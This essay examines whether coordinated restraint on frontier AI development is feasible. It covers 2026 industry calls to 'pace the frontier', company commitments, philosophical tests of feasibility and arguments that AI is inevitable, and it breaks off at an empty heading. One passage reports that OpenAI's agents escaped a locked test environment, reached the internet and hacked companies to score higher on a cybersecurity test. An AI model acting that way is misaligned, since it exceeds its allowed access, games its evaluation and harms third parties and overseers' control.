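# What counts as a credible path to coordinated restraint on AI development

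## What coordinated restraint would involve and who is now proposing it

Coordinated restraint on AI development means that two or more developers or states limit their work on advanced AI because the others do the same. The proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and respond to a worry that these systems are improving faster than their makers can learn to control them. For years the proposals came mainly from academics and campaigners. In 2026, staff, chief scientists and chief executives of rival AI companies joined them, saying publicly that they might need to slow down and that none of them could easily do it alone. Many people who share the worry still expect that the rivals will never agree.

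### Pacing, pause and halt

People in this debate use "slow down", "pause" and "stop" loosely, which makes it hard to tell what anyone has endorsed. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. A pause is a temporary stop with a way to restart. A halt has no set length, and developers may resume only after meeting stated conditions.

Company leaders favour pacing, which is the vaguest version of coordinated restraint. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AIs above a specified level of capability. An inspector could in principle check compliance with such a rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines pacing more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that popularised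 the term. He writes that companies would keep training models, but would take adequate time to align them (to make their behaviour match what the developers intend) and would let outside evaluators confirm it. His definition doesn't specify a speed, but he clearly rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

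### Restraint by one developer and by several

A single developer can hold back in two ways. If it is some months ahead, it can slow or stop for about that long, use the time for safety research, and resume before its rivals overtake it. Or it can give up frontier work for good. Neither option needs anyone's consent, but other developers carry on, and the first option also requires a lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control and then "burn its lead" on alignment research. CA23 estimates that lead at less than a month.

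Developers can coordinate restraint through agreements among companies, domestic law or a treaty. Companies could agree on common limits fastest, but competitors who jointly agree to delay their products may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A domestic law binds every developer in the country, including the unwilling, but not foreign ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American law would still slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A treaty could cover the most developers but would need the most parties to consent. It is also unsettled whether domestic or international measures should come first. The same group had earlier published a plan in which international coordination came before serious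 domestic regulation, but by August 2026 they thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

### The hardware and the few who have it

Coordinated restraint is conceivable because so few organisations can build frontier AI. A developer first adjusts a model's billions or trillions of numerical settings until it predicts text well, a stage called pretraining. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each result. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are far too slow for it, so developers buy specialised chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once, link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, and run them for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most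 advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Because the equipment is costly and bulky and uses a lot of electricity, proposals to limit AI often focus on limiting or monitoring chips.

In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which release many of their models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A company can choose to keep its own model off the market, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

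### From open letter to industry aim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. No leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and researchers would have had little to study during the pause.

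The companies' own statements began three years later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic on 4 June 2026 became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, though it did not pause its own development. The company disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. This has been the main argument for restraint ever since.

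The argument gained force after an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

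The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The request left open whether anyone should use these tools, and signing it committed nobody to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they asked no company to slow down at that moment, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some individuals went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

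The chief executives spoke on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning of catastrophe. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, with a plan for outside evaluators, coordination among democracies and eventually talks with rival states. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly kept out of earlier industry-wide calls, although he had signed the 2023 letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

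The endorsers committed to much less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a general direction without committing to specific measures. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps a promise to slow down, but nobody had yet made a promise that specified a number.

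### What the companies have done

OpenAI had by then already stopped some training on its own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the company's disclosures in *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had breached its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and reopened it under tighter restrictions. It also suspended reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the latest model it planned to release, while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy, and OpenAI confined the model to a more secure environment.

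Over the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power assigned to Astra-class models by 59.2% and gave other models 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the cut. If those two groups account for all the computing power in question, the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's suspension of reinforcement learning was a real pause, but the company restarted the training after only two weeks. It also acted alone, in response to trouble with its own systems, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back under an agreement with its rivals.

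The closest thing to a joint agreement so far is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. President Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies accepted internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord shows that the main American rivals will sign a common text, though this one doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

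Meanwhile, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the work. Critics saw the finding as evidence of hypocrisy. But the data run only from mid-August to late October, and Amodei's essay came out in the middle of that period, so they are better evidence of the momentum he was describing than of whether he kept his word.

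On 30 November, Anthropic said that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could lengthen over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. He argues that the 14-day wait prevents the tightest feedback loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), from the technology outlet InfoQ. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with two safety principles for the whole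 industry.

In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the second figure to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods add up to twelve weeks. His sum seems right, but the wait and the six-week delay are commitments that an outsider could check, and the September endorsements included no such commitments about speed.

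A shared limit would need a common measure of progress, but the companies have not agreed on one. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have both released internal figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains why capabilities could keep improving under a cap on that number. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has warned that companies under such a cap would put more into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the two companies are sharing data but disagree on how to measure progress and when to slow down.

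### A promise with a condition

Nearly everyone in this history makes slowing down conditional on others doing the same. The July signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since AI may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Amodei extends the condition to China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead.

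Many observers think that rivals will never agree to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump as obstacles, but notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Berkowitz found nobody in China who had changed their mind in a similar way. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, everyone would know the calls for a slowdown were a bid for rules that favour the companies already in front. His suspicion has some logic,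 whatever the motives of the people involved, because a company that promises to slow down when its rivals do gives up nothing if they never can.

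## How "impossible", "very unlikely" and "never tried" differ

People who predict that restraint on AI will fail often don't say whether they think it is impossible for rival developers to slow down together, very unlikely, or just something they have never tried. The difference determines what anyone should do. There is no reason to work on an impossible plan, but an untried one may be worth trying, and even a very unlikely one can be worth some effort if enough depends on it.

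### What logic and physics exclude

An outcome is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert 2017) gives the example of strikers who demand that every worker in a country earn more than the country's average wage. Likewise, no treaty could give every country a lead over all the others. An outcome is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature. Coordinated restraint is not impossible in either sense. It requires a few companies and governments to leave some chips idle or use them for something else, which they are already physically able to do.

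A very unlikely event is still possible. Even a probability of zero does not make an event impossible, although every impossible event has probability zero. Imagine picking a point at random on a line one metre long, so that stretches of equal length are equally likely to contain it. The chance of landing in a particular centimetre is one in a hundred, and in a particular micrometre one in a million. A single point has no length, so the chance of landing exactly there is zero. Yet the pick lands on some point, and that point had a probability of zero beforehand.

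The example depends on there being infinitely many outcomes. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, sets such cases aside in a footnote, assuming that they will rarely matter when someone assesses a political proposal, which seems right. But a probability of exactly zero causes a second problem that does matter in politics. Under Bayes' rule, people revise a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the claim fits the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Observers who gave an AI treaty zero probability and followed the rule would have to keep it at zero even while watching governments sign the treaty. People who call the treaty impossible but can imagine evidence that would change their mind therefore think it is only improbable.

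### Success if somebody tries

A single probability can still mislead, because it combines the chance that anyone will try with the chance that trying would work. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, separate the two by defining feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. They reject logical possibility as a definition because it is too generous. A person with no medical training could complete a delicate brain operation by luck without violating logic or the laws of nature, but the chance is too small for any sensible person to list it among the options. They also reject defining "feasible" as "likely", which is too strict. They imagine a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday morning instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible for him, because nothing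 prevents it and it would take little effort.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 2% chance that the relevant states make a serious attempt at restraint on AI, and a 40% chance that they succeed if they do. The chance of restraint is then 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%, which a forecaster could fairly call very unlikely. The plan is still feasible if 40% is a reasonable chance of success. Brennan and Southwood give no figure for what counts as reasonable. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes a minimum of 50% for the sake of argument, but is open to a lower or higher one.

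Suppose states have a 50% chance of attempting a popular but leaky plan, which would work only 1.6% of the time if tried. Its overall chance is also 0.8%. If campaigners add ten percentage points to the chance of an attempt, the leaky plan rises only to 0.96%, while the unpopular but workable plan rises to 4.8%. Supporters of the workable plan should therefore spend their time persuading people, while the leaky plan's supporters should redesign it.

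A government also shouldn't rely on the 2% when making its own decision. Lawford-Smith argues that judgments about what is feasible for an agent should leave out that agent's own motivation. The lazy father can't excuse himself by saying he is unlikely to get up. An official who advises against an AI treaty because "we would never do it" is making the same excuse.

The 40% used in the multiplication is the success rate in cases where states really do try, and those cases are probably unusual. An accident may have frightened governments, for example, or voters may have turned against the AI companies. If today's governments tried tomorrow, with their attitudes unchanged, they might do much worse. A forecast needs the success rate in the situations where an attempt would occur. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the rival accounts, describes the conditional view in terms of what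 would happen if the agent were to try, which calls instead for the success rate in present circumstances. Anyone who quotes a figure should say which rate it is.

If governments have never seriously tried to coordinate restraint, that is evidence mainly about the chance that they will try (the 2%). There is no record of successes and failures from which to estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed (the 40%). The absence of an AI treaty is therefore weaker evidence against coordinated restraint than a string of collapsed treaties would be.

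### "Can't" and "won't"

Brennan and Southwood's test resembles one that Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, applies to individuals. He proposes that a person can do something if, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck at the first attempt is possible, but by this test nobody is able to do it, because 51 attempts in 52 fail. Estlund uses the distinction to defend demanding ideals of justice against the complaint that people will never live up to them. He grants that a standard does not bind people who can't meet it, but if they merely won't, the fault may lie with them and not with the standard.

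Advocates of an AI agreement can't use this argument to dismiss the objection that governments won't restrain AI. Estlund says in the same article that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually tend to behave. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) again limits his defence to principles of justice and excludes practical proposals, and a path to restraint is a practical proposal. Its advocates can correctly reply that unwillingness is not inability, but they still have to explain why anyone would take the first step.

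### Hard limits and soft ones

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, use two tests. Under the categorical test, a plan is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature. The comparative test concerns soft constraints, which are economic, political and cultural conditions that make success less likely without excluding it. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes their wording, in which one project is more feasible than another when the agent who tries it is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

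Lawford-Smith defines both ideas using P(O | A), the probability of an outcome O given an action A. The outcome is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action for which P(O | A) is greater than zero. Its degree of feasibility is the highest P(O | A) among all the actions available to any agent. She uses the highest probability because a low chance of success with a poor action doesn't show that the outcome is hard to achieve. For example, a window is easy to break with a brick, even though staring at it is unlikely to break it. The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause but offered the laboratories nothing in return, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-designed attempt by governments could achieve.

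Hardly any serious political proposal fails the yes-or-no test, so Lawford-Smith thinks the graded version is more useful. Gilabert also warns against fixing a cut-off on the scale, because that turns it back into a yes-or-no test and hides differences between options on the same side. With a cut-off at 50%, the workable plan and the leaky plan from the earlier example would both count as infeasible, though one is 25 times as likely as the other to succeed if states try it.

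Some hard limits are only temporary. A person who speaks no Portuguese cannot hold a conversation in it today, but can enrol in a class. Lawford-Smith concludes that a claim about feasibility needs to specify a time period. Inspectors cannot use a monitoring device that nobody has built, but a government can pay engineers to build one. Gilabert adds that people who can't yet reach a demanding goal may have a duty to expand what they will be able to do later. The pacing tools that AI companies' employees requested in July 2026 would be one such expansion.

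Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that we call actions feasible or infeasible to settle which ones belong among the options we deliberate about. A cabinet that regards an AI treaty as infeasible never discusses it, even to reject it. If the label is mistaken, it can keep a plan untried for a long time, and the lack of attempts then looks like confirmation that the plan is infeasible.

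### Groups that cannot try

These tests all depend on there being someone who could try. Stemplowska illustrates the problem by imagining that everyone in the world who is able to touches their own nose next Tuesday. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so by the conditional test this is highly feasible, more so than a football team carrying out a planned move and scoring. That is absurd, because billions of people have no way to agree on it by Tuesday, or even to hear about it. In another of her examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, and can save a life only by pressing the same number. They cannot communicate, and if both choose at random, they have one chance in a thousand. They are therefore not able to save the life together in any useful sense, even though each can press any button.

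Distrust can keep people from acting together, just as separate rooms can. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, considers whether the German military was able to overthrow Hitler. It had the weapons, training and physical access. But a coup needs planning, and informants were so common that any soldier who began to plan would soon have confided in one and been killed. She argues that a group's abilities depend on those of its members, so if no soldier could do his part, the military probably could not stage a coup either, even though nobody was restraining the soldiers by force.

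The most serious philosophical objection to calling AI restraint feasible is that, as Hamlin points out, actions can be feasible one at a time without being feasible together. For example, each of two rivals can wait for the other to slow down first, but if both wait, neither slows down. Similarly, each laboratory and government might be able to slow down, and might even prefer that all of them did, while none could safely go first.

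One reply is to be strict about who the agent is. Lawford-Smith counts organised groups as agents but not uncoordinated crowds, and she treats other people's motives as part of the circumstances in which an agent acts. If a best effort by the United States would bring China into a joint attempt 10% of the time, and joint attempts work 40% of the time, then restraint is 40% feasible as a project of the two countries together but only 4% feasible as an American project. She does not want to call worldwide carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could do its part, since that would ignore the problems of collective action. Similarly, the 40% figure for AI restraint applies only to two states that can decide jointly, through a summit or a standing commission. Until they have some such arrangement, nobody can act on it.

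Stemplowska offers another reply. She counts a collective action as feasible if some set of incentives would make the people involved likely to do their parts, provided that the offer of those incentives isn't what tells them how. The condition about knowledge deals with the examples of the noses and the buttons. States meet it far more easily than strangers in locked rooms, because only a few states matter here and they can communicate through embassies. The condition about incentives is very easy to meet, since any conceivable incentive counts, even immortality. Most governments would presumably slow down for a large enough reward, so by her test they are unwilling rather than unable. The claim that states cannot hold back therefore fails her test, but it remains open whether any incentive that negotiators could actually offer would be enough.

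Philosophers also disagree about agents who can't bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with such a phobia of jellyfish, even harmless ones, that he can't make himself enter the water to save someone who is drowning, though he would easily succeed if he tried. Gilabert handles such cases by adding to the definition that the agent must also be able to try. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* contains a similar complaint, that the conditional account misses whatever prevents people from trying. In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) still maintains that people may be able to do something even if they can't bring themselves to do it.

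The addition matters for AI, whatever one thinks about Phelps. A government that would fall within a week of opening negotiations would struggle even to try for a treaty, and a good treaty text won't solve that problem. Southwood notes that many important political questions are about whether a disunited group can become united enough to act at all. A path to restraint may therefore have to begin earlier than its proponents would like, with steps that make a joint attempt possible.

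### Reaching restraint and keeping it

Lawford-Smith distinguishes an outcome's accessibility (whether agents can bring it about from where they are) from its stability (whether it would last). She notes that political proposals come with a length of time, even if nobody states it. An AI agreement that the parties could sign but would break within a month is accessible but unstable, and few people would call it a success. So the 40% in the example should also come with a length of time.

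Sceptics often leave the duration out and say that somebody will build the technology eventually. (Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), replies that such a claim should come with a number of years.) How much "eventually" proves depends on the hazard rate, which here is the chance that restraint collapses in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. If the hazard rates for successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance that restraint is still standing after n years is

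(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

The years need not be independent of one another, because each rate already takes for granted that restraint has survived so far.

If the hazard is 5% every year, restraint has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty, and it is certain to fail eventually. If the hazard instead starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on, the chance that restraint never fails is about 60%. In a third pattern, the hazard is 5% divided by the number of the year, so it is 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 1.7% in the third.

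| Yearly chance of collapse | Standing after 10 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 60% | 8% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 72% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 86% | 80% | 69% | 0 |

As long as no single year's hazard is 100%, restraint has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite sum. Because 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, the chance of survival is never greater than e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than 1. The chance of a collapse after that year can't exceed their total, so some chance of survival remains. When the hazard shrinks by a tenth each year, the sum is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, and e⁻⁰·⁵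 is about 61%, slightly above the exact answer.

The agreement in the last row of the table is sure to collapse eventually, because its hazards have no finite sum. Yet for more than 13,000 years, it is more likely to still be standing than the agreement in the row above. A proof that restraint must eventually fail is therefore of almost no use to people who care about this century.

None of this shows that the hazard would shrink. Habit and better inspection might lower it, but cheaper chips and more efficient training methods would raise it. If it started at 5% and grew by a tenth each year, restraint would have a 43% chance of lasting ten years and a 4% chance of lasting twenty. A pause meant to give safety researchers ten years only needs to last that long, so the ten-year chance is the relevant one.

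Anyone who thinks the technology must come eventually because there is always another year should accept the same argument for a treaty. If states had a 2% chance each year of reaching an agreement, they would have a 64% chance of reaching one within fifty years. Negotiators who fail can try again, but an agreement reached after a dangerous system is released could be useless, because the release may be irreversible.

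### When a small chance is worth the effort

Lawford-Smith thinks an outcome with low feasibility is sometimes worth pursuing because it would be so good, but an outcome with no feasibility never is. The usual way to make this precise is to calculate expected value, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In Gilabert's example, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first try. You have less than a 2% chance, but you should obviously pick a card, because you lose nothing by trying and have no better option.

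Efforts take resources, so their value depends on how much they change the chance of restraint. In the running example, a campaign that raised the chance of an attempt from 2% to 3% would raise the chance of restraint from 0.8% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If restraint would avert a loss of size L, the campaign is worth 0.004 × L, which would be enormous for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

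It might still be a poor use of the money. If the same people could reduce the same danger by 0.5 percentage points through technical safety research, they should do the research. Giving up that reduction is what economists call an opportunity cost, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't change the comparison, because it is the same for both options. Gilabert's strikers face a similar choice between demanding a 20% raise, with a very low chance of success, and a 10% raise that they will very probably get. He thinks they should settle for 10% if they are desperately poor. People who want restraint on AI must likewise choose between a treaty and something more modest, such as a short compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

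A failed attempt can also do harm. A badly enforced pause, for example, might drive the work into secret government programmes and leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Suppose success brings a benefit B and failure a loss F. Ignoring other downsides, a plan with a 40% chance of working is worth attempting if 0.4 × B is greater than 0.6 × F, that is, if the loss is less than two-thirds of the benefit. A plan with a 1% chance is worth attempting only if the loss is less than a ninety-ninth of the benefit.

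Maximising expected value leads to strange choices when probabilities are tiny. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest outweighs the loss. Someone who maximises expected value would hand over the wallet. To avoid this, some philosophers would let people treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in ten thousand, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men ignore that danger.

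A fixed cut-off also has problems. The chance of serious injury on a single car journey is well below Buffon's limit, but wearing a seat belt is still sensible. Whether a chance falls below the cut-off can also depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. A 1% chance of a treaty can be split into 10,000 detailed ways the treaty might come about, each with a one-in-a-million chance. And if a thousand people contribute equally to the campaign in the running example, each adds about four chances in a million. If they all ignored their own share as negligible, the full 0.4 percentage points would be lost. But those who reject any cut-off have to explain why they shouldn't give the mugger the wallet, and the dispute remains open.

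The argument for ignoring tiny probabilities has little bearing on a plan with a 1% chance, which is a hundred times Buffon's limit and ten billion times one in a trillion. If a hundred independent projects each have a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. At one in a trillion each, that chance is one in ten billion. Forecasters who make a few thousand predictions at 1% can also check whether about one in a hundred comes true, but nobody can check a forecast of one in a trillion this way. The chance that the forecaster has overlooked something about how governments behave is far greater than one in a trillion.

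## The case that advanced AI will be built regardless

Many people in the AI industry would put the chance of lasting restraint below 1%, because they expect somebody to build advanced AI whatever governments and companies decide. Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in a 2025 essay for the Guardian, excerpted in the newsletter Obsolete, and finds a stronger version of the claim among the effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. They argue that the second law of thermodynamics makes human-level AI inevitable, and write in their manifesto that the engine of progress "cannot be stopped". But the second law only describes the growth of disorder in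 isolated systems, and a world without advanced AI would also obey it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much fuller case in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, and compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. In their view, people can ban some technologies and promote others, but this will "only delay the inevitable". The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, but the argument still deserves an answer.

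### Some day, soon, or whatever anyone decides

"Inevitable" can mean that a technology will arrive some day, that it will arrive soon, or that no decision can change when or how it arrives. Only the last would make an agreement pointless. A treaty could hold for twenty years even if the technology eventually arrives, and a forecast that AI will arrive soon may be a forecast of what people will choose, which an agreement could change.

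Barnett and colleagues move between these meanings. They write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". But they also accept that bans can cause delay, and they urge readers to speed up automation because, they say, it will bring medical cures and abundance. If people can hasten or delay a technology, its arrival date is not fixed, and supporters of pacing want to change that date.

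*On Inevitability*, Borretti's essay of August 2026, argues against this move from "eventually" to "now". Human extinction is also inevitable on a long enough timescale, but nobody concludes that we should bring it about today. Borretti would replace "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. A believer might then say that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is 10-inevitable. That kind of claim can turn out false, and it is the kind that matters here. As the hazard-rate arithmetic showed, restraint that is certain to fail some day can still last as long as it is needed.

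### If research never stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the "some day" claim its most careful form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he calls it the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature and the available materials, even if no one yet knows how to build it. A basic capability is a general one, such as crossing an ocean by air, rather than a particular aircraft.

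The conjecture is plausible because there are usually many routes to an important capability. If one line of research fails or loses its funding, researchers can try another, and over centuries they have time to try most of them. Today's decisions would then affect the order and timing of discoveries, but not which ones are eventually made.

Bostrom also describes how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might continue science in general but never develop one particular technology that they could have. A permanent halt on advanced AI would be an example of the second case. Anyone who cites the conjecture against such a halt is therefore assuming that permanent, selective restraint never happens, which is the point in dispute. The conjecture also has no bearing on a temporary pause, because it doesn't specify when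 a technology will be developed.

Bostrom recommends using the freedom that remains for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Drago replies similarly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, rejecting total determinism and arguing that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. For AI, that might mean working out how to control very capable systems before building them, which would be worth doing even if the completion conjecture is true.

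### Selection by competition

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't explain why societies would fail to hold back. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposes a mechanism he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways, and some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that choose badly lose markets, territory or independence unless they copy their stronger rivals in time. Eventually, the technologies that bring wealth or military strength spread everywhere, including to places where most people disliked them.

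Japan is a good example. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and within about fifty years it had railways, a conscript army and a navy that could defeat Russia's. Japan's leaders could have refused to industrialise, but they had seen what happened to China when it fell behind.

Dafoe's argument is the most serious of these, because the mechanism works even if everyone would prefer a different outcome. He says it applies best over long periods and to whole systems of competing societies, and that people looking at one decade or one industry will find plenty of room for choice. The claim that somebody must build superintelligence by 2030 concerns a few companies over a few years, which is the scale at which the mechanism is weakest. Selection through conquest and bankruptcy is slow. It can work quickly only if governments and companies act early because they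 fear rivals will overtake them, and then their beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology.

Competition also favours technologies that benefit whoever adopts them, and a developer gains no advantage from being first to build a system it can't control. But developers would be acting on the advantage they expect, and they could all be wrong. Governments can learn from watching a few reckless adopters fail with a bad tank design, but a sufficiently dangerous AI might leave them no chance to correct the mistake.

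Competitive pressure also depends on the rules. If a country that breaks an agreement loses its supply of chips, it has less to gain by cheating. Kulveit, in a LessWrong criticism of the Mechanize essay, objects that its argument leaves out the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated today but thinks the trend is towards deliberate action on a larger scale. Even if that is right, coordination would have to improve a lot within a few years to help with AI.

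Some determinists make a weaker claim than Mechanize does. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts the label "technodeterminist" in the sense that one can predict much about a society from how it produces its goods. Rice farming, for example, needs irrigation, and somebody has to pay for the irrigation and control it. This claim is about what technology does to societies once they have it, so a person could accept it and still think that societies have some choice about which technologies to develop.

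### Inventions made twice

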